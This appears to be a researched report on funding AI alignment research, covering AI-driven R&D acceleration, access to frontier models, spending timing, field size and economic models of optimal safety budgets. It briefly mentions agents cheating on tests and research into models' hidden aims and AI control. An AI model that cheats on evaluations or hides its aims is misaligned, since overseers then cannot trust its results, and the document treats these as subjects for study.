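A company can use the same agents to make its models more powerful. The best outside evidence on how much this helps is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered this figure very uncertain.

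Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the company's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the answers came from informal polls and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Kwa (2026), whose modelling others at METR dispute, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Every model he tried implied that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good as the old.

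Anthropic told METR that AI mainly helps its researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. So far, then, Anthropic has shown that AI can make researchers more productive. An alignment nonprofit could get the same benefit, but only in proportion to the number of researchers it already has. METR's measure also relies on tasks that are easy to check, so AI may help less with conceptual alignment work.

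If AI speeds up capability research more than alignment research, alignment researchers can get less done before a dangerous system arrives, even though they work faster. Suppose the system is four years away at the old pace, and AI doubles the pace of capability research, so that it arrives in two. If alignment researchers work one and a half times as fast, they get three years' worth of work done in that time instead of four. Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect AI to speed up alignment research less. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, but some serious faults may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, and testing each fix would then take far longer.

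None of this is a good reason for alignment nonprofits to stop using agents. Frontier labs will automate their research anyway, and a nonprofit that refused to buy tokens would slow down only its own work. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues for directing advanced models towards safety. He thinks the most frightening outcome is that AI makes capability research much faster while safety still depends on a few slow humans. He also wants developers to hold back their most dangerous work, because more AI labour may not make up for too little time.

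The case for caution is stronger for particular projects. A better way to train a strong model from a weak one's mistakes might make future AI safer, but it might also make the next product more capable. Resolution plans to publish quickly by default, after checking whether its findings could be misused. Even knowledge of how to automate research well could speed up capabilities work as well as safety work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it could give others a roadmap for going faster. Alignment nonprofits would also have found that evidence useful.

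### What money cannot buy from a lab

Outsiders can buy AI labour only from models that companies are willing to sell. Anthropic had not released the three models it trained between July and October 2026, and The Indian Express links those models to the company's recent acceleration. Resolution expects the most advanced models to stay unavailable to most people for long periods. A lab may share them only with organisations that have excellent security, or it may not be allowed to share them at all. Resolution gives this as one reason to be large, because a single organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects.

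A nonprofit that depends on a lab's models also has a reason not to offend the lab. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they have given it access and tokens for its research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Resolution considered joining a lab, which would have solved its problems with access and security. It stayed independent partly so that it could speak out if its research turned up only obstacles ("We might need to yell"). That may be harder if the lab it wants to criticise can cut off its agents.

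When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, it said that frontier labs were uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI also called independent research essential, because outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans.

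Outsiders may not always need the best model. Sonnet 5 came close to matching Anthropic's own alignment training on a model slightly more capable than itself, and much of the other work in that study used small models that anyone can download. Competition between labs also helps, since a nonprofit that loses access to one company's models can buy access to another's. But faults that appear only in the newest models can't be studied on older ones, and those faults may matter most.

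### Spend now, or wait for better AI

If AI labour keeps getting better and cheaper, a funder could do more by keeping its money for a year or two. Suppose a dollar buys g times as much useful research next year, the money earns interest at a rate i in the meantime, and there is a probability p that the research comes too late to matter. Waiting a year is better if

(1 + i) × g × (1 − p) > 1

If interest is 5 per cent and AI labour becomes twice as useful per dollar, waiting is better unless p is above 52 per cent. Researchers' salaries are unlikely to fall, so g is about 1 for them, and waiting is worse if p is above 5 per cent. This suggests paying people now and saving some of the money to buy AI labour later.

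However, g and p tend to rise together, because the progress that makes agents better researchers also brings dangerous systems closer. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own development less than a year away. If that extrapolation is right, a funder that waits two years for better agents may have waited too long. A slowdown like the one Anthropic's chief executive called for in September 2026 would lower p and make saving more attractive.

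Better agents will also need people to direct them, and those people take years to train. A funder that saved all its money for tokens might be able to afford millions of agent-hours in 2028 but have nobody to set the problems or judge the answers. Good tests of alignment are also worth paying for now, because every later generation of agents can use them. Some of what a laboratory learns by working with today's agents, such as how they cheat, may still be useful with the next ones.

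Resolution argues for large grants now, because models have only recently become able to make real progress in theory. Coefficient's grant is a compromise between spending and waiting, since Resolution can start hiring and buying tokens immediately, but about a third of the money depends on what it turns out to need. Other donors have less choice, because most of the wealth in Anthropic's shares is locked up until at least 2027. Agents will probably be better by the time that money arrives, so donors who have cash today can do more by paying for the people and tests those agents will need.

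## What each order of magnitude can buy

The table shows what yearly budgets from $100,000 to $100 billion can buy. A donor can pay one researcher for a year with the smallest budget, but would have to build a field well over a hundred times the size of today's to spend the largest. The estimates use a cost of $400,000 per person per year, including computing and overheads, although a researcher working alone on a stipend can cost much less.

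| Yearly sum | People at $400,000 each | What runs short first | How well the argument holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | one, on a stipend | a funder's attention | very well |
| $1 million | 2 or 3, or about 10 on stipends | a funder's attention | very well |
| $10 million | 25 | reviewers' time | well |
| $100 million | 250 | leaders and managers | fairly well, once there is a leader |
| $1 billion | 2,500 | experienced researchers, founders and grantmakers | partly, and better over several years |
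| $10 billion | 25,000 | people able to direct and check the work | poorly, unless AI does most of the research |
| $100 billion | 250,000 | almost everything except money | hardly at all within a few years |

### One researcher, or ten

When the Long-Term Future Fund made the case for its own budget, it put a typical stipend at about $100,000 a year. At that rate, $1 million pays for roughly 10 person-years. The fund expected $1 million to support both 5 to 10 people in training and 2 to 5 established independent researchers. It considered this close to the minimum for a funder of its kind, and noted that the same money could deliver 200,000 to 250,000 bed nets.

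Money buys research most reliably at this scale because trained researchers are already looking for funding. Usually more than two-thirds of the fellows in each MATS cohort applied to the fund, which considered many of their applications competitive. MATS had already selected and trained them, so the fund's $100,000 bought more than it would have if the fund had needed to do that itself.

Small sums can also keep people in the field. After FTX collapsed, one participant in a forum debate said they knew researchers who had turned down prestigious careers for alignment and then waited a long time for money that funders had promised. Other researchers were lending these colleagues their own money.

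The usual obstacle is that no funder considers the application, since most large funders don't make grants below a few hundred thousand dollars. A fund that considers smaller applications can soon find uses for more than $1 million. If two-thirds of the 120 fellows MATS had room for in summer 2026 applied for a year's stipend, funding them all would cost $8 million.

### The Alignment Project

The UK-led Alignment Project shows what tens of millions of dollars can fund. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and new partners later raised the total to £27 million (about $36 million). The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reports that the 60 winning projects are in 8 countries.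 The average grant was about £450,000 ($600,000), which would pay one person $400,000 a year for a year and a half, or a slightly larger team on university salaries.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. At the same average cost, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects, so the extra £12 million paid for 27 more from the same pool of applicants. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more. Some of those projects were presumably rejected on quality, so it is unclear how much of that money the institute could have spent well.

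The project also attracted established academics from other fields without asking them to leave their jobs. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. £450,000 is far less than the $4 million that Myers estimated for a change of subject in biomedicine, but some winners may not be changing subject much. Silverstein had already developed the training method with a colleague, and her work with Ganguli will also examine whether a related change makes training faster, which would interest any AI company.

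In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute expected to open another round that summer. It later announced on the website for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. So far, the £27 million is a one-off sum. To give away £27 million every year, a fund would need an endowment of £540 million, assuming a 5 per cent annual return after inflation.

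A professor with a single grant can hire an experienced researcher for a year or two. Taking on a doctoral student is a much bigger risk unless the professor can count on further grants, because the student needs support for several years.

### Organisations with $100 million

At $400,000 per person, $100 million pays 250 people for a year. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the UK's AI Security Institute as the largest employer, with 75 people working on AI safety. A donor who wanted to spend $100 million a year on one organisation's salaries would need to build one more than three times that size.

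Donors have mostly spent more on each person instead. Coefficient Giving recently recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research over two years. That is over $35 million a year, enough for 87 people at $400,000 each, but McAleese counted 10 people at Redwood in 2025. Redwood will probably grow, but is unlikely to grow ninefold. Coefficient has been encouraging the organisations it supports to plan for more computing and higher salaries. Resolution, with up to $160 million, hopes to employ 40 to 80 people.

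Money at this level helps most when someone is ready to lead the work. Redwood already had an experienced research team, and Resolution had Geoffrey Irving. Within months, a donor can give such people the computing power and colleagues they lack. Finding another leader like Irving could take years, and the donor might have to persuade that person to leave an organisation that also needs them.

### When a budget passes the whole field's payroll

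If 1,400 people work in AI safety and each costs $400,000 a year, paying all of them costs $560 million a year. With less than that, a donor can mostly fill gaps by supporting people who have no job in the field, raising low salaries or buying computing for existing teams. With more, the donor could pay everyone, including people now paid by companies and governments. The rest of the money would have to fund new researchers, new organisations or AI labour, or else go into higher pay.

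The $400,000 is a rough average. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 in salary alone. In October 2026, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* that Anthropic was advertising alignment jobs at $350,000 to $500,000, and that OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares for research on reducing the risks of advanced AI. With overheads and computing, these people cost well over $400,000. Researchers at Timaeus, most policy staff and people on stipends cost less.

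The number of people is at least as uncertain. McAleese found that technical staff were increasing by 21 per cent a year, which would take his 600 in September 2025 to about 760 by December 2026. But he may have missed many lab employees. He counted 105 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a version of Parmy Olson's column, reports that the research firm Glass.ai counted 373 at those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI. Glass.ai counted generously, even including people who report bugs for a reward, but OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic still called its figure too low. Replacing McAleese's 105 with 373 raises the total from 1,400 to about 1,670. Others put the whole field at a few thousand.

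| People counted | At $250,000 each | At $400,000 each | At $600,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760, technical staff only | $190 million | $304 million | $456 million |
| 1,400 | $350 million | $560 million | $840 million |
| 1,670, with the higher count for labs | $418 million | $668 million | $1 billion |
| 3,000 | $750 million | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |

The payroll is the number of people times the cost of each, so a 10 per cent error in either changes it by 10 per cent. Leaving out staff whom the labs already pay, 105 by McAleese's count, lowers the payroll for 1,400 people only slightly, to about $520 million.

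Donors' money can also raise salaries without adding anyone to the field. An older METR advertisement, apparently from 2023, offered $158,000 to $276,000, and both ends of the range have since risen by about 80 per cent. The two jobs may differ, and METR has to compete with the labs for staff. But if the cost of employing everyone in the field rose as much, the same 1,400 people would cost $1 billion instead of $560 million. Segye Ilbo reports that, by LinkedIn's measure, employers' demand for AI safety staff rose 91 per cent in a year.

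What money can buy changes gradually around $560 million. Many of the 1,400 people in the field already have secure jobs, so a donor will run out of current researchers who need funding before spending that much. But thousands of people are trying to enter the field, and even above $560 million a donor can hire some of them without much difficulty.

### One funder's billion

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about as much as it directed to all causes in 2025, when its total giving passed $1 billion for the first time, according to its chief executive (Berger, 2026).

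The $1 billion far exceeds the field's annual payroll, but it covers more than one year. Redwood's $70 million covers two years, and Epoch AI's $68 million covers three. Together they total $138 million, or about $58 million a year. If those two grants are typical, the 2026 commitments will pay out around $420 million a year, which is below the payroll. If Coefficient commits another $1 billion in each of 2027 and 2028, the grants will overlap and payments will approach $1 billion a year.

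Much of the money also pays for things other than alignment research. In 2025 Coefficient's technical team made about $140 million of the $351 million in grants. If its share stays the same, it will commit about $400 million in 2026. The rest supports work such as security and programmes for newcomers. Some of this will lead to more alignment research later, but not all of the $1 billion buys research this year.

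Coefficient's commitments will have grown about sixfold in two years. The number of people in the field grew by perhaps 37 per cent a year between 2022 and 2026, and at that rate it would less than double in two years. If commitments had grown by 43 per cent a year instead, they would have taken five years to reach the same level, and headcount would have grown nearly fivefold. Slower growth in funding would have left far fewer jobs unfilled and given newcomers time to become mentors.

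Coefficient favours spending faster because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years and expects other donors to arrive with much more money. Organisations take time to hire and expand, so it believes a dollar is worth more to them today than in two years. This is a good argument for giving existing organisations the money to grow, but a weaker one for funding research that needs people nobody has trained yet. Coefficient itself reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

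### What proposals for billions would pay for

People who propose spending billions on AI safety mostly accept that alignment researchers cannot use that much money. In 2026 the blog The Counterfactual suggested recruiting senior researchers from AI companies at $500,000 to $1 million a year. At $1 million each, $10 billion would hire 10,000 people for a year. Glass.ai estimated in March that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had just over 11,000 employees between them, including lawyers and sales staff. A donor who wanted to slow AI down might welcome hiring away most of these companies' staff, but hiring on that scale would soon push salaries far above $1 million.

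The Counterfactual proposes spending most of the first few billions on films, advertising, lobbying and elections, because those industries already know how to use large budgets. Its own figures suggest that AI safety could match its opponents' spending for far less than $10 billion. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, its largest political group had $125 million for elections, and Meta was spending $65 million on state campaigns. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* adds that the most expensive American public awareness campaign its author could easily find, against smoking, cost about $80 million a year. Matching all four amounts would take $375 million.

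A bigger campaign might even do harm. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* warns that AI safety would provoke a backlash if it advertised as heavily as Coca-Cola, which spends around $4 billion a year. The gap in political spending between the AI industry and safety groups has narrowed since The Counterfactual described it. In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the industry's main election group had received no new donations that quarter, while groups supporting AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

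None of this is alignment research, although it could affect whether anyone uses the research. The Counterfactual argues that without legislation, companies can ignore any safety technique they find inconvenient. That is a reason to fund policy work, but such work doesn't help a company whose managers want to make a model safe and don't know how.

Computing can absorb much larger sums. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* suggests that funders should aim for perhaps $1 billion to $50 billion a year within two or three years, with AI systems doing much of the extra work. At the $22 an hour that agents cost in the study by Wen and colleagues, $1 billion buys about 45 million agent-hours. If a person spends six minutes checking each agent-hour, the checking alone requires nearly 2,300 people, more than the 1,400 now in the field. With $50 billion, those 1,400 people would have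 about four seconds to check each agent-hour. Spending on this scale can produce useful research only if most results need no human check, or if AI systems can check them reliably.

Whether computing counts as alignment research depends on what people do with it. Running experiments on a model's hidden aims clearly counts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes that the government spend several billion dollars training very large models. Researchers could then see dangerous abilities years before companies found it profitable to build them. They would learn a great deal, but the government would also be creating those abilities earlier, and a thief or a careless official could release them.

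That risk is one reason security costs so much. A laboratory with a dangerous model needs protected hardware and people who can defend the model against a foreign intelligence service. It can hire many of them from outside AI, but it will compete with frontier labs, whose listings on 80,000 Hours' job board recently called for security skills in nearly half of cases. Good security prevents theft of a model without changing the model's goals, so it counts as alignment research only when a laboratory needs it to run its experiments.

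Prizes can commit billions of dollars without employing anyone. The Counterfactual suggests billion-dollar prizes for solving important technical problems. If a $1 billion prize has a 10 per cent chance of being won, it costs the donor $100 million on average, but the donor has to keep the full amount available. Until someone wins, the money pays for no research, though the offer may persuade others to fund some.

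The Manhattan Project is the usual example of what a government can do with billions. The Foundation for American Innovation estimates that it cost $24 billion in today's money, or about $6 billion a year if most of the spending took four years. Most of its roughly 130,000 workers built or ran factories for uranium and plutonium, and the scientists had a fairly clear idea of what those factories needed to produce. Alignment has no equivalent design for 25,000 people to carry out, and its closest equivalent to a factory is a data centre running AI agents whose work few people can check.

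A donor with $10 billion could invest it at a 5 per cent return and spend $500 million a year indefinitely, a little less than the field's payroll. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called DC asked for ideas on how the OpenAI Foundation should use its stake in OpenAI, then worth $180 billion. One respondent, who had ChatGPT write out the details, proposed a gradual start. For six months the foundation would renew existing grants and make a few small new ones. In the first year it would spend between $450 million and $850 million on trials and on systems for auditing grants. It would move to billions a year only after that, using the methods that had withstood attempts to cheat them.

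The foundation would mostly pay for results, and would set aside 5 to 10 per cent of each large programme's budget to reward people who showed how to game its measures. This would reveal bad measures before they became expensive. The plan would also postpone most of the spending by two or three years, although its author admitted to expecting powerful AI soon and did not resolve the conflict between the two.

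### A million alignment researchers

One participant in a forum debate warned that every newcomer enlarges a field's network, which always has a downside and only sometimes helps. Another strongly disagreed, and hoped for a million people working on technical alignment, at a cost of more than $100 billion a year. The second participant could think of no field that had progressed faster by limiting recruitment, and argued that even medicine, which wastes a lot of effort, would have achieved less without research from China. John Wentworth's objection that so many newcomers would take over the field's standards applies fully to this proposal.

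The price is also too low. A million people for $100 billion comes to $100,000 each, which covers a Long-Term Future Fund stipend but leaves nothing for managers or computing. At $400,000 each, they would cost $400 billion, which is more than 1 per cent of the United States' GDP (just over $310 billion; Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

At $400,000 each, $100 billion would pay 250,000 people. The field would have to grow to that size from 1,400 people, and the time this takes depends on its growth rate. The table uses annual rates of 21 per cent (McAleese's figure for technical staff), 37 per cent (how fast the whole field may have grown since 2022) and 100 per cent.

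| Yearly budget, all spent on people | People | Years at 21% growth | Years at 37% growth | Years if the field doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2,500 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $10 billion | 25,000 | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| $100 billion | 250,000 | 27 | 16 | 7 to 8 |

More money could speed up growth, and so could public alarm about AI. But a field that doubles every year always has at least as many people in their first year as people who could teach them. Even if alignment doubled every year for five years, it would have about 45,000 people, at a cost of $18 billion a year. A donor who wanted to spend $100 billion a year by then would have to put more than four-fifths of it into computing, AI labour or something other than research.

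## How large a budget for alignment is reasonable?

Estimates of what society should spend on making AI safe range from under $1 billion a year to several trillion, partly because people apply different standards. Some ask what avoiding a catastrophe would be worth and express the answer as a share of national income. Some want safety to get a fixed fraction of what companies spend on making AI more powerful. Others start from the field's absorptive capacity, the amount it can spend in a year before extra money stops producing useful work. A budget of $1 billion is tiny compared with national income or the cost of data centres, but it is nearly twice what it might cost to employ everyone now working in AI safety.

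### What avoiding a catastrophe is worth

Stanford economist Charles Jones made the best-known estimate based on the stakes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), using the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think AI will be at least that dangerous over the next decade, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

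Jones begins with the value of a life, which US government agencies put at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. This single payment comes to between 5 and 10 per cent of income a year when spread over the 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives.

People would pay that much only if the money removed the whole risk, so Jones also needs to know how well spending works. His condition for the best budget is

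s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk that remains. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

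In his full model, η changes with the amount spent. The baseline has a 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

| Assumptions | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
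| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The average result was 8.1 per cent of GDP, and about two-thirds of the simulations gave at least 1 per cent, or $310 billion a year. A third gave zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

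These budgets are hard to reconcile with Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 per person, and in the baseline it lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. That reduction is worth only about $25,000 per person, because Jones values a life at about $7.5 million by the time the danger arrives, when people will be ten years older. The gap seems to arise because his equation includes the protection from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years' costs are included, optimal spending falls to zero in the baseline, and probably in most of the simulations too.

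Large budgets can still pass the corrected test if the risk is higher. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If the risk is 5 per cent and the rest of Jones's baseline is unchanged, the best budget would be about 8 per cent of GDP.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid the risk from AI, even if that risk were as low as the least worried experts think. But that figure is for a guarantee that AI would turn out well. Nobody can offer one, and a research budget buys only a chance of making AI safer.

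### How quickly effectiveness falls

Jones has no data on what safety spending achieves, so he chooses values that seem plausible and varies them. His formula also makes returns fall very slowly. If spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, removes half of the removable risk, the first dollar reduces risk only twice as much as the last. People who doubt that money is fungible expect returns to fall much sooner, perhaps within the first few billion dollars, as funders run out of experienced researchers.

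Suppose, for example, that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years, and that spending $1 billion a year over that period would remove a hundredth of that risk. In the United States, with 340 million people, this would save 34,000 lives on average. At $10 million per life, that is worth $340 billion, and it would cost $10 billion. If each additional $1 billion a year worked as well, the country should spend $100 billion a year and remove the risk entirely.

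Now suppose that doubling the budget makes it only 23 per cent more effective. That is how Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guessed research would respond to money. With a budget of x billion dollars a year, the benefit over the decade is 340·x^0.3 billion dollars and the cost is 10x billion. An extra dollar just pays for itself when

102·x^(−0.7) = 10

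which gives x ≈ 28. The best budget is therefore about $28 billion a year, or 0.09 per cent of US GDP. Raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion would add $900 billion to the cost over the decade but only about $680 billion to the benefit.

The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. Its outer columns use the two ends of the range that Cook and Corlouer considered likely.

| Share of the risk removed by $1 billion a year | Best yearly budget if doubling it adds 7% to the effect | If doubling adds 23% | If doubling adds 52% |
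|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.9 billion | $28 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| 0.1% | $300 million | $1 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 0.01% | $23 million | $38 million | $19 million |

The bottom row is close to Jones's baseline, in which $1 billion a year for a decade would remove about 0.01 per cent of the risk. The chance of extinction and the value of a life are the same throughout the table, yet the best budget ranges from $19 million to $1.9 trillion. People who disagree about the right budget could therefore be disagreeing almost entirely about how much spending reduces the risk.

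Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agreed that society should invest much more, but questioned the value Jones places on preventing extinction because governments pay far less to prevent a comparable disaster. By her generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids, which she guesses has halved the danger. That is about $750,000 for each American life saved on average over ten years, a tenth of the value Jones uses. Using her figure in the example above would cut the best budget from $28 billion to about $700 million. However, past spending is weak evidence of what a government should spend. The asteroid programme may be too small, since only 9 per cent of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

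In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked what the money would pay for. In the pandemic, by contrast, people knew which sacrifices would lower the risk. He noted that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how quickly it develops. If so, their cost includes whatever people lose by getting better AI later. He suggested climate change as another comparison, and put US spending on preventing it at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column published in India by DT Next, also points out that Jones doesn't say how anyone would spend $300 billion a year, and suggests it might go to salaries for scientists, lawyers and diplomats, plus a lot of computing.

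Despite these problems, funders need some estimate of the stakes to tell whether a project is worth its price. With a 1 per cent risk and lives valued at $10 million each, a project that removed one ten-thousandth of the risk would be worth $3.4 billion to Americans alone. Paying a brilliant researcher $10 million is easy to justify on those terms. But we can't infer from the size of the danger that a project worth $3.4 billion exists, or that a funder would recognise it.

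### A share of what AI companies spend

A company can commit a fixed share of its spending to safety without estimating the chance of extinction. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., *Science*, 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. It cited estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The proposed third covers much more than alignment, including work on bias, tests for dangerous abilities and defences against misuse. The paper justified the fraction by the scale of the risks but didn't calculate it from them.

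A fixed share would make safety budgets grow as companies build more powerful models, which need more testing. It could also help companies that want to be careful but fear falling behind. Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business that AI labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each may keep racing if it expects the others to race regardless. A rule that applied to all of them would reduce the disadvantage of spending more on safety.

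Campaigners often compare safety grants with the cost of building AI. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported capital spending plans for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, or roughly $740 billion in total. The $1 billion of AI grants that Coefficient planned for the year is about 0.14 per cent of that. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), counting differently, put philanthropic spending on AI safety and security research at about $1 for every $400 invested in advancing AI, or 0.25 per cent.

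The comparison with capital spending understates safety's share in two ways. Grants leave out the safety research that labs pay for themselves, and the $740 billion includes buildings and chips that will last for years, many of which companies will use to serve customers rather than to develop new models. The comparison also overstates the share, because the $740 billion leaves out the salaries of the people who make AI more powerful and the $1 billion covers much besides alignment. Bengio and colleagues wanted a third of research budgets to go to safety. Nobody has proposed spending a third of the $740 billion on it, which would be $247 billion.

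Computing inside a single lab gives a fairer comparison. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. If that week was typical, the company would have to devote more than five times as much to reach a third. At a lab that spent $10 billion a year on research computing, the safety portion would rise from $600 million to about $3.3 billion.

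A newer proposal would set safety's share by law. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.

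Regulators would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, since many projects serve both purposes. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from the computing they set aside for safety. A company that used this computing for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum share for safety would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it. But a lab that had to publish its code might keep its newest methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

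More computing also brings diminishing returns. In Gan's model, half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of the lab's computing. Raising that share from 5 to 25 per cent would use five times as much computing but make the lab learn only 62 per cent faster. The model relies on assumed rather than measured returns, but it shows why a large share of resources need not produce a large share of the progress.

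Finding people would be harder than finding computing power. OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 11,000 employees. Even if only half of them do research, a third of the researchers would be more than 1,800 people, about five times the number of safety staff Glass.ai counted at those companies. The companies could meet a quota sooner by relabelling existing work as safety work.

The more basic objection is that the cost of making AI more powerful is a poor guide to how much useful safety research there is to pay for. If chips doubled in price, a company that spends a fixed share of its research budget on safety would have to spend more on it even if its researchers had no new ideas. If investors lost faith in AI and companies cut their research, their safety budgets would shrink too, while the models they had already built would be as dangerous as before.

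### What the field can absorb

Funders who base budgets on absorptive capacity start with the good projects they already know of and expand as fast as the field can train people. The field's payroll is roughly $560 million. If the number of people grew by 21 per cent a year, payroll would reach about $1.5 billion a year after five years, or $2.7 billion at 37 per cent growth. Budgets could grow faster if AI systems took over more of the research and people found quicker ways to check it.

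This approach makes it likely that each grant will go to someone who can use it well, and it lets funders learn from early projects before paying for bigger ones. It also lowers the risk that an influx of newcomers will weaken the field's standards, and it suits a field with too few grantmakers.

But capacity depends partly on what funders have offered. Researchers seldom plan a $50 million laboratory when the largest grant is $2 million, so a funder who waits for good proposals may conclude that the field has no use for more money. Funders can also mistake the limits of their own procedures for limits of the field, as Coefficient's surge of grants in August 2026 suggests.

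A budget based on capacity may also be too small for the danger. If researchers need ten years to solve the important problems and have only four, steady growth will leave them unprepared. How much waste a funder should accept in exchange for speed then depends on when dangerous AI is likely to arrive.

### Spending now or later

Cook and Corlouer modelled that decision for a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each year the funder can spend some of it on research and some on influencing how companies and governments develop AI, and can invest the rest. The funder aims to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well.

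The model's user chooses when AGI is likely to arrive, how hard it is to make safe, how fast the funder's savings grow and how quickly returns to spending fall. In the standard version, 3 per cent of research goes out of date each year, and influence becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. A little more work hardly helps when the field is badly unprepared, then progress makes a big difference for a while, and after that further work adds little. The model can also include a warning that AGI is about to arrive, after which the funder spends heavily on last-minute work.

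These are the approximate shares of its capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030, for three median dates for AGI:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

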